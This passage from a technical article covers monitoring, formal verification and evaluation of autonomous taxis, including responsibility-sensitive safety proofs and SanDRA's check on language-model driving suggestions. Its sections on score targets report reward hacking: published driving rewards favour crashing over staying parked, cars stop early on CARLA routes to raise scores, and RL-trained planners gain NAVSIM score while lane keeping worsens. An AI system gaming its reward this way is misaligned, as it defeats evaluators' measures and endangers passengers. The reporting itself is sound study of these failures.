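| Red light (a) | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
| Red light (b) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| Red light (c) | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
| Collision (a) | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
| Collision (b) | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
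| Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms | 0% | 75% | 100% | |

ProbGuard raised an alarm before the violation in every scenario, which Wang and colleagues report as a detection rate of 100 per cent. This rate makes the monitor look more useful than it is. At the only threshold without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. One evaluation takes about 0.1 seconds, so a warning 0.01 seconds ahead is useless. In the first collision scenario, a car at 10 m/s would have about 2.4 m left after the computation. At the threshold of 0.7, most warnings come well before the violation, but the monitor also raises an alarm on every safe drive.

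The comparison with *REDriver* is also mixed. At its strictest setting, *REDriver* warned earlier than ProbGuard at its lowest threshold in three scenarios, later in two and at the same time in two. Wang and colleagues measured false alarms only for ProbGuard, so it is unclear which is better at the same false-alarm rate.

They learned each model from 30 runs, but their own analysis calls for 185 to 1,016 runs to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that the estimated probability is within 0.1 of the true one. Even with enough runs, the guarantee would not cover a badly chosen set of states. The method assumes that the future depends only on the current state, so a model without a statement about the stop arm could not learn that buses with extended arms matter.

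#### Checking many possible futures

A planner often generates several possible futures before it chooses one, and a monitor can check them all. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026) divides each rule into a condition on the recorded past and a requirement on the predicted future. For example, if the record shows that a school bus has extended its stop arm and not yet folded it in, the monitor rejects every predicted trajectory in which the taxi passes the bus, and the planner chooses among the rest.

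The time needed for checking grows with the number of predictions. Ulus reports that a monitor needs tens to hundreds of nanoseconds for each observation, and that a modern system may generate thousands of predictions with hundreds of states each. At 100 nanoseconds per state, checking one rule on 3,000 predictions of 300 states takes 90 milliseconds. Checking a whole traffic code would take far longer unless the monitors shared computation, as Ulus proposes. His article describes the design but does not test it on a vehicle. The predictions would also still depend on what the perception software reports.

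### Records from outside the vehicle

Other people and machines record some of what the taxi cannot. Under the definition, an outside record helps if it distinguishes two traces that the taxi cannot tell apart. A camera on the school bus films a taxi that passes the stop arm, whether or not the taxi's software detected the arm. Roadside cameras can show a crash around the corner. Recordings from other vehicles can show events such as the car behind braking.

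Emergency services have the best record of the ambulance's delay, a position log that shows where the ambulance slowed down and for how long. To attribute forty seconds of the delay to the taxi, an investigator has to match this log with the taxi's record, so the two clocks must agree to within a few seconds. The hospital may know what happened to the patient, but her doctors may be unable to say whether the forty seconds made a difference.

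Insurers learn about harm that appears late. If a passenger's neck starts to hurt two days after the trip, her claim may be the first sign that the safety condition failed. Claims are an imperfect record, because some injured people never file one and some claims are exaggerated or false.

All of these records intrude on privacy. A bus camera that films a passing taxi also films the children getting off the bus. A patient's medical file is far more sensitive than anything needed to check a traffic rule, and an operator that combined such files with trip records could learn where its passengers live and whom they visit. An investigator can often manage with much less information. For the third-party condition, the emergency service could give the investigator only the time, place and length of the delay, without identifying the patient.

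If buses broadcast the live position of their stop arms, a taxi can detect for itself, and obey, an arm that it cannot see. But anyone with a transmitter could try to stop traffic by imitating a bus, so the messages would need digital signatures, and somebody would have to manage the keys for every bus in the city. A taxi would also need a rule for when a bus's radio and arm disagree. Stopping is the safer choice at a school bus, unless an ambulance is waiting behind.

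Trust also matters for the taxi's own record, because the operator controls it. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report about the October crash with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The report left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian, although the company had the video. Having a regulator or another independent body hold a copy that the operator cannot change would guard against such omissions, but that body would also have a record of where each passenger went.

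## Judging a finished trip and ensuring the next one succeeds

After the example trip, an investigator can use the taxi's record, the bus's video and the ambulance's position log to decide which conditions the trip met. The engineers preparing tomorrow's trips have no such evidence, because they do not yet know how pedestrians and ambulances will move. The investigator and the engineers can use the same formula, but they must solve different mathematical problems.

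### The two problems

Let $\varphi$ be a formula, such as the rule that the taxi stands still until the bus's arm is in, and let $x$ be the trace of a finished trip. In outcome evaluation, the investigator has to find out whether this one trace satisfies the formula:

$$x \models \varphi$$

For design-time achievement, let $C$ be the vehicle with its software. Let $e$ be an environment, meaning everything on a trip that $C$ does not control, including other road users, the weather and sensor errors. Together they produce a trace $x(C,e)$. The engineers choose a class $E$ of environments, and the vehicle has to satisfy the formula in all of them:

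$$\text{for all } e \in E:\quad x(C,e) \models \varphi$$

If that is too demanding, they can allow a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of failures:

$$\Pr_{e \sim D}\big[x(C,e) \models \varphi\big] \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

Here $D$ is the frequency of each environment. Nobody knows $D$ exactly, and it changes when the fleet moves to another city or the school holidays end. The stricter version does not need $D$, but somebody still has to decide which environments belong in $E$. If $E$ includes only environments where pedestrians wait at the kerb, a proof does not cover a child who runs into the road.

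Even a simple class of environments can be too large to test case by case. If a single pedestrian decides each second whether to walk or stand still, one minute allows 2⁶⁰ different environments. Testing them all at a million per second would take more than 36,000 years.

Old recordings are also of limited use for judging new software, because $x$ depends on $C$. If the new version brakes earlier for the van, the driver behind reacts differently, and no recording of the old version shows how.

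### The cost of checking and the cost of building

A program can check a finished trace by working backwards from its last state. At each moment, "P until Q" is true if Q is true, or if P is true and "P until Q" holds at the next moment. The other operators have similar rules. Checking a formula with ten operators against the 15,000 states of a 25-minute trip takes about 150,000 simple steps, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. Time limits add some bookkeeping, but the work still grows roughly in proportion to the length of the trip.

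Designing a controller is much harder than verifying one. Verification tries to show that a finished controller satisfies the formula throughout $E$, whereas synthesis tries to compute such a controller from the formula alone. In 1989, Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner treated synthesis from linear temporal logic as a game between the controller and its environment. They showed that it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as *Finite LTL Synthesis is EXPTIME-complete* (2016) recounts. For a formula of size $n$, the time grows like $2^{2^n}$, which is about 4 billion for $n=5$ and about 10⁷⁷ for $n=8$.

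The two exponentials come from two translations, each of which can increase the size exponentially. The first turns the formula into an automaton that may guess how the rest of the trace will go. A program checking a finished trace can look ahead to see which guess was right, but a controller has to act before the rest of the trace has happened. The second translation therefore produces an automaton that keeps track of every combination of guesses still open.

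Synthesis is not generally easier just because every trip ends. In 2015, De Giacomo and Vardi found the same doubly exponential complexity for finite traces as for infinite ones. *Finite LTL Synthesis is EXPTIME-complete* claims a lower complexity, but later work has continued to use the 2015 result.

A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden changes of mode, as when the taxi switches from driving to yielding. Verification is undecidable for hybrid systems in general, so no algorithm gives a correct answer for all of them. This is because a hybrid system can simulate any computer program by storing numbers in its continuous quantities. An algorithm that could always determine whether such a system reaches a collision could therefore also determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

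Proofs about a real taxi may still be possible despite these results, because the doubly exponential complexity is a worst case over all formulas, and many useful ones are far easier. A restricted form called GR(1) separates assumptions about the environment from guarantees about the system. *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024) gives the complexity of GR(1) synthesis as singly exponential in the number of yes-or-no statements, and polynomial if that number is fixed. Engineers have used GR(1) in robotics, according to *A Tableau Method for the Realizability and Synthesis of Reactive Safety Specifications* (2022). A controller for the bus rule needs only a few yes-or-no statements, such as whether the arm is out and whether the taxi is at the stopping point.

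Undecidability means no method works for every hybrid system, but a proof about a particular system may still be possible. An engineer can also overestimate where each vehicle could go. If the overestimates never overlap, the vehicles cannot collide in the model. If they do overlap, a collision may or may not be possible.

A proof does not guarantee that the next trip will succeed, because it covers only a model of the street. Leahy and colleagues point out that designers cannot model aspects of the environment they do not know about, so they have to rely on expectations. The vehicle may also change its surroundings, for example if pedestrians learn that it always brakes and start to cross in front of it.

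For some conditions, no controller exists, however much computing time is available. If $E$ includes a burst water main that closes every route to the destination, no taxi can guarantee arrival within 25 minutes. The engineers then have to exclude such events from $E$ or accept a failure rate.

### What hindsight adds

Suppose the taxi is waiting at a junction and has to make room for an ambulance by pulling to the left or right before the ambulance driver shows which way she will turn. Her path is clear only if the taxi pulls to the side opposite her turn. Whichever way she turns, there is a correct choice, and an investigator who knows which way she went can easily name it afterwards. But no rule for choosing in advance works in both cases.

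A pedestrian's next step causes the same difficulty. Suppose the taxi reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s². From speed $v$, it stops within

$$d = 0.3\,v + \frac{v^2}{16}$$

An autonomous taxi travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) needs 9.25 m to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 8 m ahead, the taxi hits her. At 9 m/s it would have stopped in time, so an investigator can conclude that driving 1 m/s (3.6 km/h) slower would have prevented the crash.

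That is true of this pedestrian, but the next one might step out 2 m ahead of the taxi. To be able to stop for him, the taxi would have to drive at about 13 km/h past everyone on the kerb. If people line the whole route, the 9 km trip takes 40 minutes and the arrival condition fails. Even at that speed, the taxi couldn't stop for somebody who stepped out half a metre ahead. Responsibility-sensitive safety and similar mathematical models therefore assume that other road users behave reasonably.

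It can therefore be easy to check after a trip that there was no collision, even if this was impossible to guarantee beforehand, and a crash does not prove that the vehicle drove badly.

### Careful driving and good outcomes

The quality of the driving and the outcome can vary independently:

| | No crash | Crash |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful driving** | The taxi waits at the bus and everyone gets off safely | The taxi slows down near parked cars, but a child runs out too close for it to stop |
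| **Careless driving** | The taxi drives past the extended arm while no child is crossing | The taxi drives past the extended arm and hits a child |

In the ordinary cases, top left and bottom right, the result matches the driving. In the other two, a judgement based only on the crash record would misjudge the driving. The careless pass without a crash fails the legal condition, but much careless driving breaks no specific rule.

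*Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) begins with a case that is hard to place in the table. On 13 September 1899, Henry Hale Bliss got off a streetcar near Central Park in New York and was helping his companion down when an electric taxi hit him. A parked truck had left the taxi little room, so it was passing unusually close to the streetcar. Bliss died the next day, the first person in the United States to die in a car crash. The authorities charged the driver with manslaughter, but he was acquitted because the crash was unintentional.

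The outcome was plainly bad, but it is less clear whether the driving was. New York had no traffic code until 1903, and there is no record that the driver was speeding or reckless. But the streetcar crews called the place a "dangerous stretch" because of the many accidents there that summer. The driver could perhaps have expected passengers to step down and slowed before entering the gap.

The 2025 paper, most of whose main authors work at Waymo, proposes a concept called Drivership for judging such cases. It defines good driving as what a driver ought to do and plausibly can do, which differs from what drivers usually do. After a minor motorway crash, people may expect the other driver to leave the scene, though they think both drivers ought to pull onto the shoulder. The paper adds a third kind of expectation, about what could improve traffic. Both drivers might take the next exit before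 stopping, which lowers the risk of a second crash.

Drivership also covers courtesy when nobody is in danger, so poor Drivership is not always a safety problem. The paper therefore distinguishes poor driving without a risk of harm, poor driving with a risk of harm, and proper driving in a situation that is risky anyway. It concludes that a risk can be reasonable even if it results in a severe collision, as long as the driver behaved properly.

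To apply this, an evaluator needs a standard for proper behaviour. Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired human driver whose eyes are on the conflict. The evaluator simulates the same conflict with this driver and compares her response with the vehicle's. This removes some hindsight bias, because the vehicle is compared with a achievable response rather than a perfect one. But the verdict depends on the driver model. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues cite a test that compared two other models, both from a UN regulation, with recordings of real drivers. One model generally reacted later than the humans, and the other earlier.

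### Judging by results alone

A critic could reply that the public should ignore standards of behaviour and judge only results, since a pedestrian's injuries are the same whether or not the taxi behaved properly. Such standards also give the manufacturer something to argue about after every crash, and Waymo has an obvious interest in a standard that can excuse some crashes. Rules about behaviour can backfire too. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues themselves describe insurance premiums that depend on how often a driver brakes hard, which give drivers a reason to avoid hard braking even when it would prevent a collision.

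*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) supports part of this view for the design of driving software. It sums up the advice of two standard textbooks as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". The 2018 RAND framework by Fraade-Blanar and colleagues is also close to this view. It recommends that regulators and the public focus on public safety during development and leave technical progress to the developer, but it accepts measures of driving behaviour as evidence of safety because crashes are rare.

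The main weakness of judging by results is that crashes are rare even when the driving is careless. Suppose a fleet passes 100,000 school buses, 1,000 of them carelessly. A careless pass leads to a crash once in 1,000 times and a careful one once in 100,000 times. On average, the careless passes cause one crash and the careful passes cause 0.99. A careless pass is 100 times as likely to cause a crash, yet about half the crashes follow careful driving, and judging by crashes alone would miss about 999 of the 1,000 careless passes.

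Results are therefore useful for judging a large fleet over a long period, where luck averages out, but they are a poor basis for judging a single trip or deciding what to repair. An engineer who waits for crashes will find the careless passes late, and may spend as much effort on crashes that no reasonable change would have prevented.

### When the score becomes the target

If a developer uses an outcome score to train software or to decide when a new version is ready for release, the software tends to improve at whatever raises the score, which may differ from good driving. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

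In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Knox and colleagues examined published reward functions for driving. In nine of these, they could compare the reward for a car that stays parked with the reward for one that crashes halfway to its destination, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher reward.

For example, suppose the taxi earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 4 for a crash. Crashing halfway along the 9 km route earns 0.5 points, which is more than the zero it earns by staying parked. Raising the penalty to 10 points makes staying parked better than a certain crash on this route. But a taxi that crashes every 10 km would still break even, so any taxi safer than that would score higher than one that stays parked. For driving to score higher only when the taxi averages more than a million kilometres between crashes, the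 penalty has to be a million points.

Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even distance for each of the nine rewards. None required driving safer than their estimate for a drunk American teenager, although one of the nine was for a racing game. If the penalty is very large from the start of training, the program may learn never to move, so they suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

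#### Stopping early for a higher score

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, measured how much a car could gain by stopping early under CARLA's old scoring formula. If infractions multiply the score by $I$ per kilometre on a route of $L$ kilometres, a car that completes a fraction $x$ can expect a score of about

$$100\,x\,I^{Lx}$$

which is highest at $x = -1/(L \ln I)$. For their software, $I$ was about 0.43 and $L$ about 10.3 km, so the best plan was to stop after 1.18 km. They made the car stop after 1.5 km. Its average score rose from 0.96 to 5.10 out of 100, while the share of the route it completed fell from 68.5 to 11.5 per cent. The driving was no better, and a passenger would have been left far from her destination.

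No good entry on the public leaderboard completed more than 18.1 per cent of its routes. Zimmerlin and colleagues infer that all the good entries stopped early, deliberately or not, though a car that gets stuck also completes little of its route. They propose multiplying the completed share by the infraction factor per kilometre, so that driving further always raises the expected score. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses this score for CARLA's long validation routes.

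#### Gains on the score, losses elsewhere

In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied planners trained first to imitate human drivers and then improved by reinforcement learning. The first version of the NAVSIM score gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. To confirm this, the researchers built 42 pairs of trajectories that matched on everything the score measures, with one trajectory in each pair going the wrong way for an average of 8.8 m. The mean difference in score was 0.00002.

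Two of the planners, ReCogDrive-2B and NoRD, used this score as their reward in reinforcement learning, and the table shows each before and after that training. Heading jitter measures how unsteadily the planned direction changes, and lower is better.

| Measure | ReCogDrive-2B before | After | NoRD before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM score, version 1 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.738 | 0.846 |
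| Correct direction | 0.980 | 0.967 | 0.946 | 0.963 |
| Lane keeping | 0.860 | 0.802 | 0.813 | 0.827 |
| Heading jitter (radians) | 0.50 | 1.69 | 0.99 | 0.78 |

ReCogDrive-2B's score rose while its lane keeping and direction got worse. This side effect is not inevitable, since NoRD improved on every measure in the table, but NoRD started from a lower score and had more room to improve. In the example trip, a developer who trains only for punctuality and few injuries likewise risks making the car's behaviour towards the ambulance worse.

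NAVSIM's version 2 adds the missing measures to the score, but this helps only partly. When Zhu and colleagues applied version 2 to the same ReCogDrive-2B trajectories, the total still rose from 0.834 to 0.854 because gains on other measures outweighed the loss in lane keeping.

An improvement can also depend on how the simulator carries out the plan. The researchers tested a planner called Qwen-Drive on 288 difficult scenes in two settings: one where a simulated controller steered the car along the planned path, and one where the simulator moved the car exactly as planned.

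| How the simulator moved the car | Road departures before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Controller follows the plan | 66 | 27 |
| Exact playback of the plan | 26 | 111 |

In an earlier playback test, 82.6 per cent of the trained planner's plans included slowing down. But the planner made a new plan every half second, and in 196 scenes every new plan set a higher speed for the same moment than the previous plan had. Before reinforcement learning, this happened in one scene. The controller may have smoothed out such requests, but Zhu and colleagues have not isolated the cause.

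The playback result shows that the measured gain depends on both the planner and the controller. A manufacturer that replaces the controller therefore has to test the combination again, even if it leaves the planner unchanged. Qwen-Drive would not necessarily leave the road 111 times in practice, because a real car has a controller and obeys physics.

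## What mathematical proof can guarantee

A mathematical proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions, including ones that nobody thought of, while a test result covers only the situations that somebody tried. The proof's value for the example trip therefore depends on whether its assumptions hold on the street.

The best-known driving rules with a mathematical proof are responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and automated-driving technology, proposed them in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They argued that test driving alone could never provide enough evidence of safety. They estimated that human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours, and that showing a car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles of driving. This testing would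 have to be repeated after every change to the planning software.

They also ruled out a promise that the car will never be in a crash. A car with others on all sides on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it, and the only way to avoid such situations is to stay parked. RSS aims lower, at a car that never causes an accident and makes up for reasonable mistakes by others. It turns the legal duty of care into five rules:

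- Do not hit the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on right of way.
- Take care where the view is limited.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

### The minimum following distance

The first rule requires a distance from which the car behind can always stop in time. Let $v_r$ be the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ the speed of the car in front. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as the model allows, at $b_{\max}$, and stops after

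$$\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

Unlike the German motorway formula, RSS assumes that the rear car may be accelerating at its maximum rate $a$ during its response time $\rho$. In that case it travels

$$v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2$$

and reaches the speed $v_r + a\rho$. It then brakes at a guaranteed rate of at least $b_{\min}$, which takes a further

$$\frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}$$

Because $b_{\min}$ is smaller than $b_{\max}$, the front car stays slower once the two speeds are equal, and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. For it to remain positive at the end, the starting gap must exceed

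$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\ v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}$$

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s², guaranteed braking of 4 m/s² and front-car braking of 8 m/s².

| Distance (m) | Response time 0.5 s | Response time 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car, at its initial speed while responding | 10.0 | 20.0 |
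| Rear car, extra from accelerating | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Rear car, braking | 57.8 | 66.1 |
| Front car, braking (subtracted) | −25.0 | −25.0 |
| Minimum gap | 43.2 | 62.6 |

The slower response adds 19.5 m. Almost half of this comes from assuming that the car is accelerating when the danger arises, because it then starts to brake from a higher speed.

### From one distance to a theorem

In RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is below the minimum. The rear car must then make the proper response, which is to brake at $b_{\min}$ or more after the response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

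The proof is by induction over time. A car that sets off with a safe gap cannot hit the car in front without first entering a dangerous situation. At the moment it enters one, the gap equals the minimum safe distance, which is just enough for the proper response to prevent a collision. Once the gap is safe again, the same argument applies again.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to sideways distance. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so each responds in the direction that became unsafe last. If another car drifts into the taxi's path, the other car has to stop drifting. At junctions, the rules depend on which route has priority, but a green light does not entitle a car to hit somebody who is stuck in the junction.

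The resulting theorem is that there are no collisions if every road user obeys the rules. Under RSS, a car that obeys the rules is also never to blame, but this follows from its definition of responsibility, which covers only road users that failed to make the proper response. In some crashes, nobody is responsible by this definition. For example, a car may swerve at the last moment around a stationary vehicle that the taxi behind could not see. The taxi has no room to swerve and hits the stationary vehicle. The taxi was allowed to assume that the car ahead would keep a safe distance from whatever was in front. The driver who swerved broke that rule but was not in the crash.

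Researchers have checked parts of this reasoning by computer. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars following the lengthwise rules do not collide, then carries the proof over to compiled code. Monitors derived from the proved model check whether a simulated car moves as the model assumes. Manas and colleagues report that Rizaldi and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to verify a safe-distance rule.

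Safety proofs cover only the scenarios that somebody has modelled. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) explains that each driving scenario needs its own rule and its own safety proof.

### What the proof assumes

| Assumption | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| The car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | Harder braking, or a front car that stops almost instantly because it hits a lorry |
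| The taxi can brake at 4 m/s² or more | Ice, or worn brakes |
| The taxi responds within half a second | An overloaded or crashed computer |
| Hidden road users move at reasonable speeds | A speeding car behind a building, or a child who sprints out from behind a bus |
| The taxi knows who has priority | A wrong map, or a police officer's gesture that the software misreads |
| Measured positions and speeds are correct | Missed pedestrians and wrong distances |

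The proof also assumes that the hardware and software work as designed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this functional safety and leave it to other engineering standards, so RSS covers only whether the car's decisions are safe.

IEEE 2846, a standard published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in 2022, lists the kinds of behaviour by other road users for which a safety model needs a stated limit, such as how hard they may brake and how long they take to respond. It does not prescribe the limits, so one manufacturer could assume that the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and another could assume 6 m/s². In the example, the lower figure reduces the minimum gap from 43.2 m to 34.8 m. If both manufacturers state their assumptions, a regulator can see the difference and ask for evidence.

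Errors in perception can invalidate the proof even if the other limits hold. If the taxi's sensors measure the front car's speed as 22 m/s when it is actually 20 m/s, the formula gives a gap of 37.9 m, which is 5.3 m too short. In the worst case, the taxi hits the stopped car at about 23 km/h even though it followed the rule exactly.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent sensing subsystems should detect every object. They say that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to support a target of one fatality per billion hours. Less data is needed because the failure probabilities of independent subsystems multiply. If each of two subsystems fails in one hour out of 32,000, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. If only 1 per cent of one subsystem's failures also affect the other, joint failures are about 300 times as common,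 and such a small overlap is hard to rule out.

### Checking possible futures during the drive

RSS fixes its rules before the drive, while online verification checks each plan during the drive against everything other road users could legally do next. Pek, Althoff and colleagues published such a method in 2020, and *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applies the approach to a car whose decisions come from a language model.

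The program first computes where each road user could be at each moment. Suppose a car ahead is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 3 m/s². It will be between 6 and 11.5 m further on after one second, and between 6.25 and 26 m further on after two. The program treats all of that space as occupied. It then computes the taxi's reachable set, which contains every position and speed the taxi could reach without entering occupied space. If the set is empty at any moment, the program rejects the plan.

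The occupied areas grow so fast that the method works only over short periods. Lin and colleagues looked 1.6 seconds ahead in their tests. To stay safe beyond that, the car keeps a fail-safe manoeuvre ready. The manoeuvre ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill, or following the car ahead under a controller that engineers have proved correct. The car adopts a new plan only if that plan also leaves it with a fail-safe manoeuvre. Otherwise it carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre it already has. A car that starts with a fail-safe manoeuvre therefore always has one, as long as other road users stay within the assumed limits.

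The fail-safe manoeuvre also makes up for a weakness in the reachable sets. Exact sets are generally too hard to compute, so Lin and colleagues use a simplified model that overestimates what the car can do. An empty set rules a plan out for certain, but when the set is not empty, a planner still has to find a safe path, because a real car may not have one.

#### SanDRA

In Lin and colleagues' system, SanDRA, a program describes the traffic in words and a language model ranks three actions, such as "decelerate and follow the lane". Another program translates each action into a temporal-logic formula and checks it with reachable sets. The car takes the highest-ranked action that passes, or a fail-safe manoeuvre if none does.

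In one test, a car approached a junction at 7.7 m/s after the user had told it to drive faster. The model's first two suggestions involved moving into the right lane, and both would have caused a collision. The third, slowing down in lane, passed. When the researchers also required the car to obey three German traffic rules, that action failed too. The car was going too fast to keep a safe distance unless it braked abruptly, and another rule forbids abrupt braking without good reason. The car therefore made a fail-safe stop.

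The researchers then compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver without such a check, in a motorway simulator. The table shows the results for dense traffic on four lanes, with 30 runs per method and 30 time steps per run. "Likely" means SanDRA predicted one probable path for each vehicle, and "all" means it accounted for everything each vehicle could do. The distance includes only runs without a collision.

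| Method | Runs without a collision | Steps without a collision or rule violation | Distance (m) | Steps in fail-safe mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 8.0 | 94.8 | – |
| SanDRA, likely | 73.3% | 10.9 | 93.7 | 6.8% |
| SanDRA, likely, with traffic rules | 96.7% | 19.9 | 68.4 | 25.0% |
| SanDRA, all | 100% | 14.1 | 88.6 | 7.4% |
| SanDRA, all, with traffic rules | 100% | 20.9 | 70.1 | 26.9% |

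The two versions that considered all possible movements avoided every collision, both here and in the two other traffic settings. Each run lasted only six seconds, so these versions drove for 18 minutes in total. The tests are consistent with the proof but add little evidence.

Avoiding collisions did not ensure that the car obeyed traffic rules, and even the best version broke a rule in almost a third of its steps. Lin and colleagues explain that most runs began with the car too close to the vehicle ahead, so it first had to brake hard. Adding the traffic rules reduced the distance travelled by about a fifth.

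Speed is another obstacle to using this system on the road. The safety check took 0.033 seconds on average, but GPT-4o, the language model in these runs, took 5.56 seconds to answer in a separate test. The simulated car made a new decision every 0.2 seconds. A simulator can wait for the answer, but a real car would have to fall back on its fail-safe manoeuvre. Even a much smaller model on a local computer took 0.67 seconds.

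### Proving that the car reaches a goal

A parked taxi satisfies every rule so far. Goal-aware RSS adds a destination. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes its logic, in which a statement has four parts:

$$\{A\}\ \alpha\ \{B\} : S$$

A proof can guarantee that if condition $A$ holds when the car starts manoeuvre $\alpha$, then the manoeuvre ends with goal $B$ achieved, and safety condition $S$ holds throughout. In ordinary Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), $A$ is a safe gap, $\alpha$ is the proper response and $S$ is the absence of a collision.

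The main case study is a car that has to cross a lane of traffic and stop at a given point on the shoulder. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that the original RSS rules are necessary but not sufficient for this task. A car that only avoids collisions may stay in its starting lane until it has passed the stopping point, as happened in simulation. Speeding up to merge ahead of another car can also fail, because the car may then be going too fast to stop in the right place.

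To find $A$, the engineer divides the manoeuvre into stages and works backwards from the goal. Suppose the example taxi is travelling at 10 m/s and needs to stop for the ambulance in a space at the edge of the road, 60 m ahead. Braking at 4 m/s² takes 12.5 m, and a three-second lane change takes another 30 m. The taxi must therefore start changing lanes at least 42.5 m before the space, which leaves it 17.5 m, or 1.75 seconds, to find a gap in the next lane. The starting condition has to guarantee such a gap. If the condition is false, the theorem does not guarantee that the taxi will reach the space.

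Proofs of progress therefore need a different kind of assumption about traffic. To avoid a collision, the taxi needs limits on what other vehicles do, such as how hard they brake, and it can always respond by stopping. Traffic in which every vehicle has stopped for good still satisfies RSS. The taxi can make progress only if other vehicles leave room, and it cannot force them to.

A proof that the passenger arrives within 25 minutes would need such assumptions for the whole route. If the taxi averages 10 m/s while it is moving, the 9 km take 15 minutes. The proof would have to assume that the bus, the ambulance, the van, the traffic lights and every queue together delay the taxi by no more than ten minutes. The van alone may delay it by nine. An operator can estimate from traffic records how often this assumption holds, but the estimate gives only a probability of arriving on time.

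### The guarantee is about blame

Critics can object that a pedestrian's injuries are just as serious when the car is not to blame. In an example from RSS itself, a pedestrian faces a red light at a crossing while a car approaches on green. The car may drive at normal speed on the assumption that she will wait. If she steps out too late for it to stop, it hits her, but under RSS it is not responsible.

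One reply is that the rules also require the car to compensate for other people's mistakes. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* explains that a car must swerve into the next lane to avoid a sudden obstacle if this does not cause another crash. This duty prevents some collisions that would be somebody else's fault. But it applies only when the car has a way to escape, and the car plans its escape by assuming that the other road user will carry on as before.

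The theorem states that collisions would disappear if everyone complied, but not everyone does on today's roads. In the German motorway recordings, many drivers followed too closely even under a formula with much more generous braking assumptions.

Blame also doesn't cover some harm to the passenger. RSS allows a front car to brake at up to $b_{\max}$, so the taxi could brake at 8 m/s² for the van, strain its passenger's neck and still comply. The objection is therefore right that RSS compliance doesn't prove the safety condition. The guarantee is still useful, because a manufacturer controls only its own car and could keep a promise never to cause a crash.

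### Cautious parameters and progress

Assuming the worst about everyone slows the taxi in traffic as well as beside a crowded kerb. If the taxi assumed that the car in front could stop instantly, its minimum gap at 20 m/s would rise from 43 to 68 m, and other drivers would keep moving into that gap. If it assumed that any hidden road could contain a car at any speed, it could never turn out of a side street.

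The required gap depends heavily on the parameters. At 108 km/h, the values in the worked example require 83 m, while the German motorway formula, which assumes much harder braking and a faster response, requires 11 m. In city traffic, the taxi that braked gently from 10 m/s and stopped 1.2 m from the van would have broken the RSS rule with the example's parameters, because it began braking 21.2 m away and the minimum was 21.9 m.

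Longer gaps also reduce the number of vehicles a lane carries. At 20 m/s, a lane of 4.5 m cars carries about 1,500 an hour at the 43 m gap and about 1,070 at 63 m.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this trade-off and want regulators to set the parameters. They add that shorter gaps are justified because automated cars can respond faster and brake harder than human drivers. Online verification can also help because it uses the actual positions of nearby vehicles. In the lightest traffic tested, the version of SanDRA that considered all movements without enforcing traffic rules covered 113.6 m, almost as far as DiLu's 116.5 m. In dense traffic, safety still reduced the distance covered, and no method can avoid that loss without assuming more about other drivers.

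### Learned components

Modern driving software relies on neural networks that are too large and irregular for this kind of proof. A common solution is to design the car so that the proof doesn't depend on them. In the simplex architecture, a complex controller drives most of the time, and a decision module switches to a simple one before the RSS condition fails. Engineers then have to prove only that the simple controller is safe and that the switch happens early enough. SanDRA treats its language model similarly, so a bad suggestion can slow the car but should not make it crash.

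This approach works for planning, because a small program can check a plan, but not for perception, because the decision module and the simple controller inherit the perception networks' errors, as an onboard monitor does.

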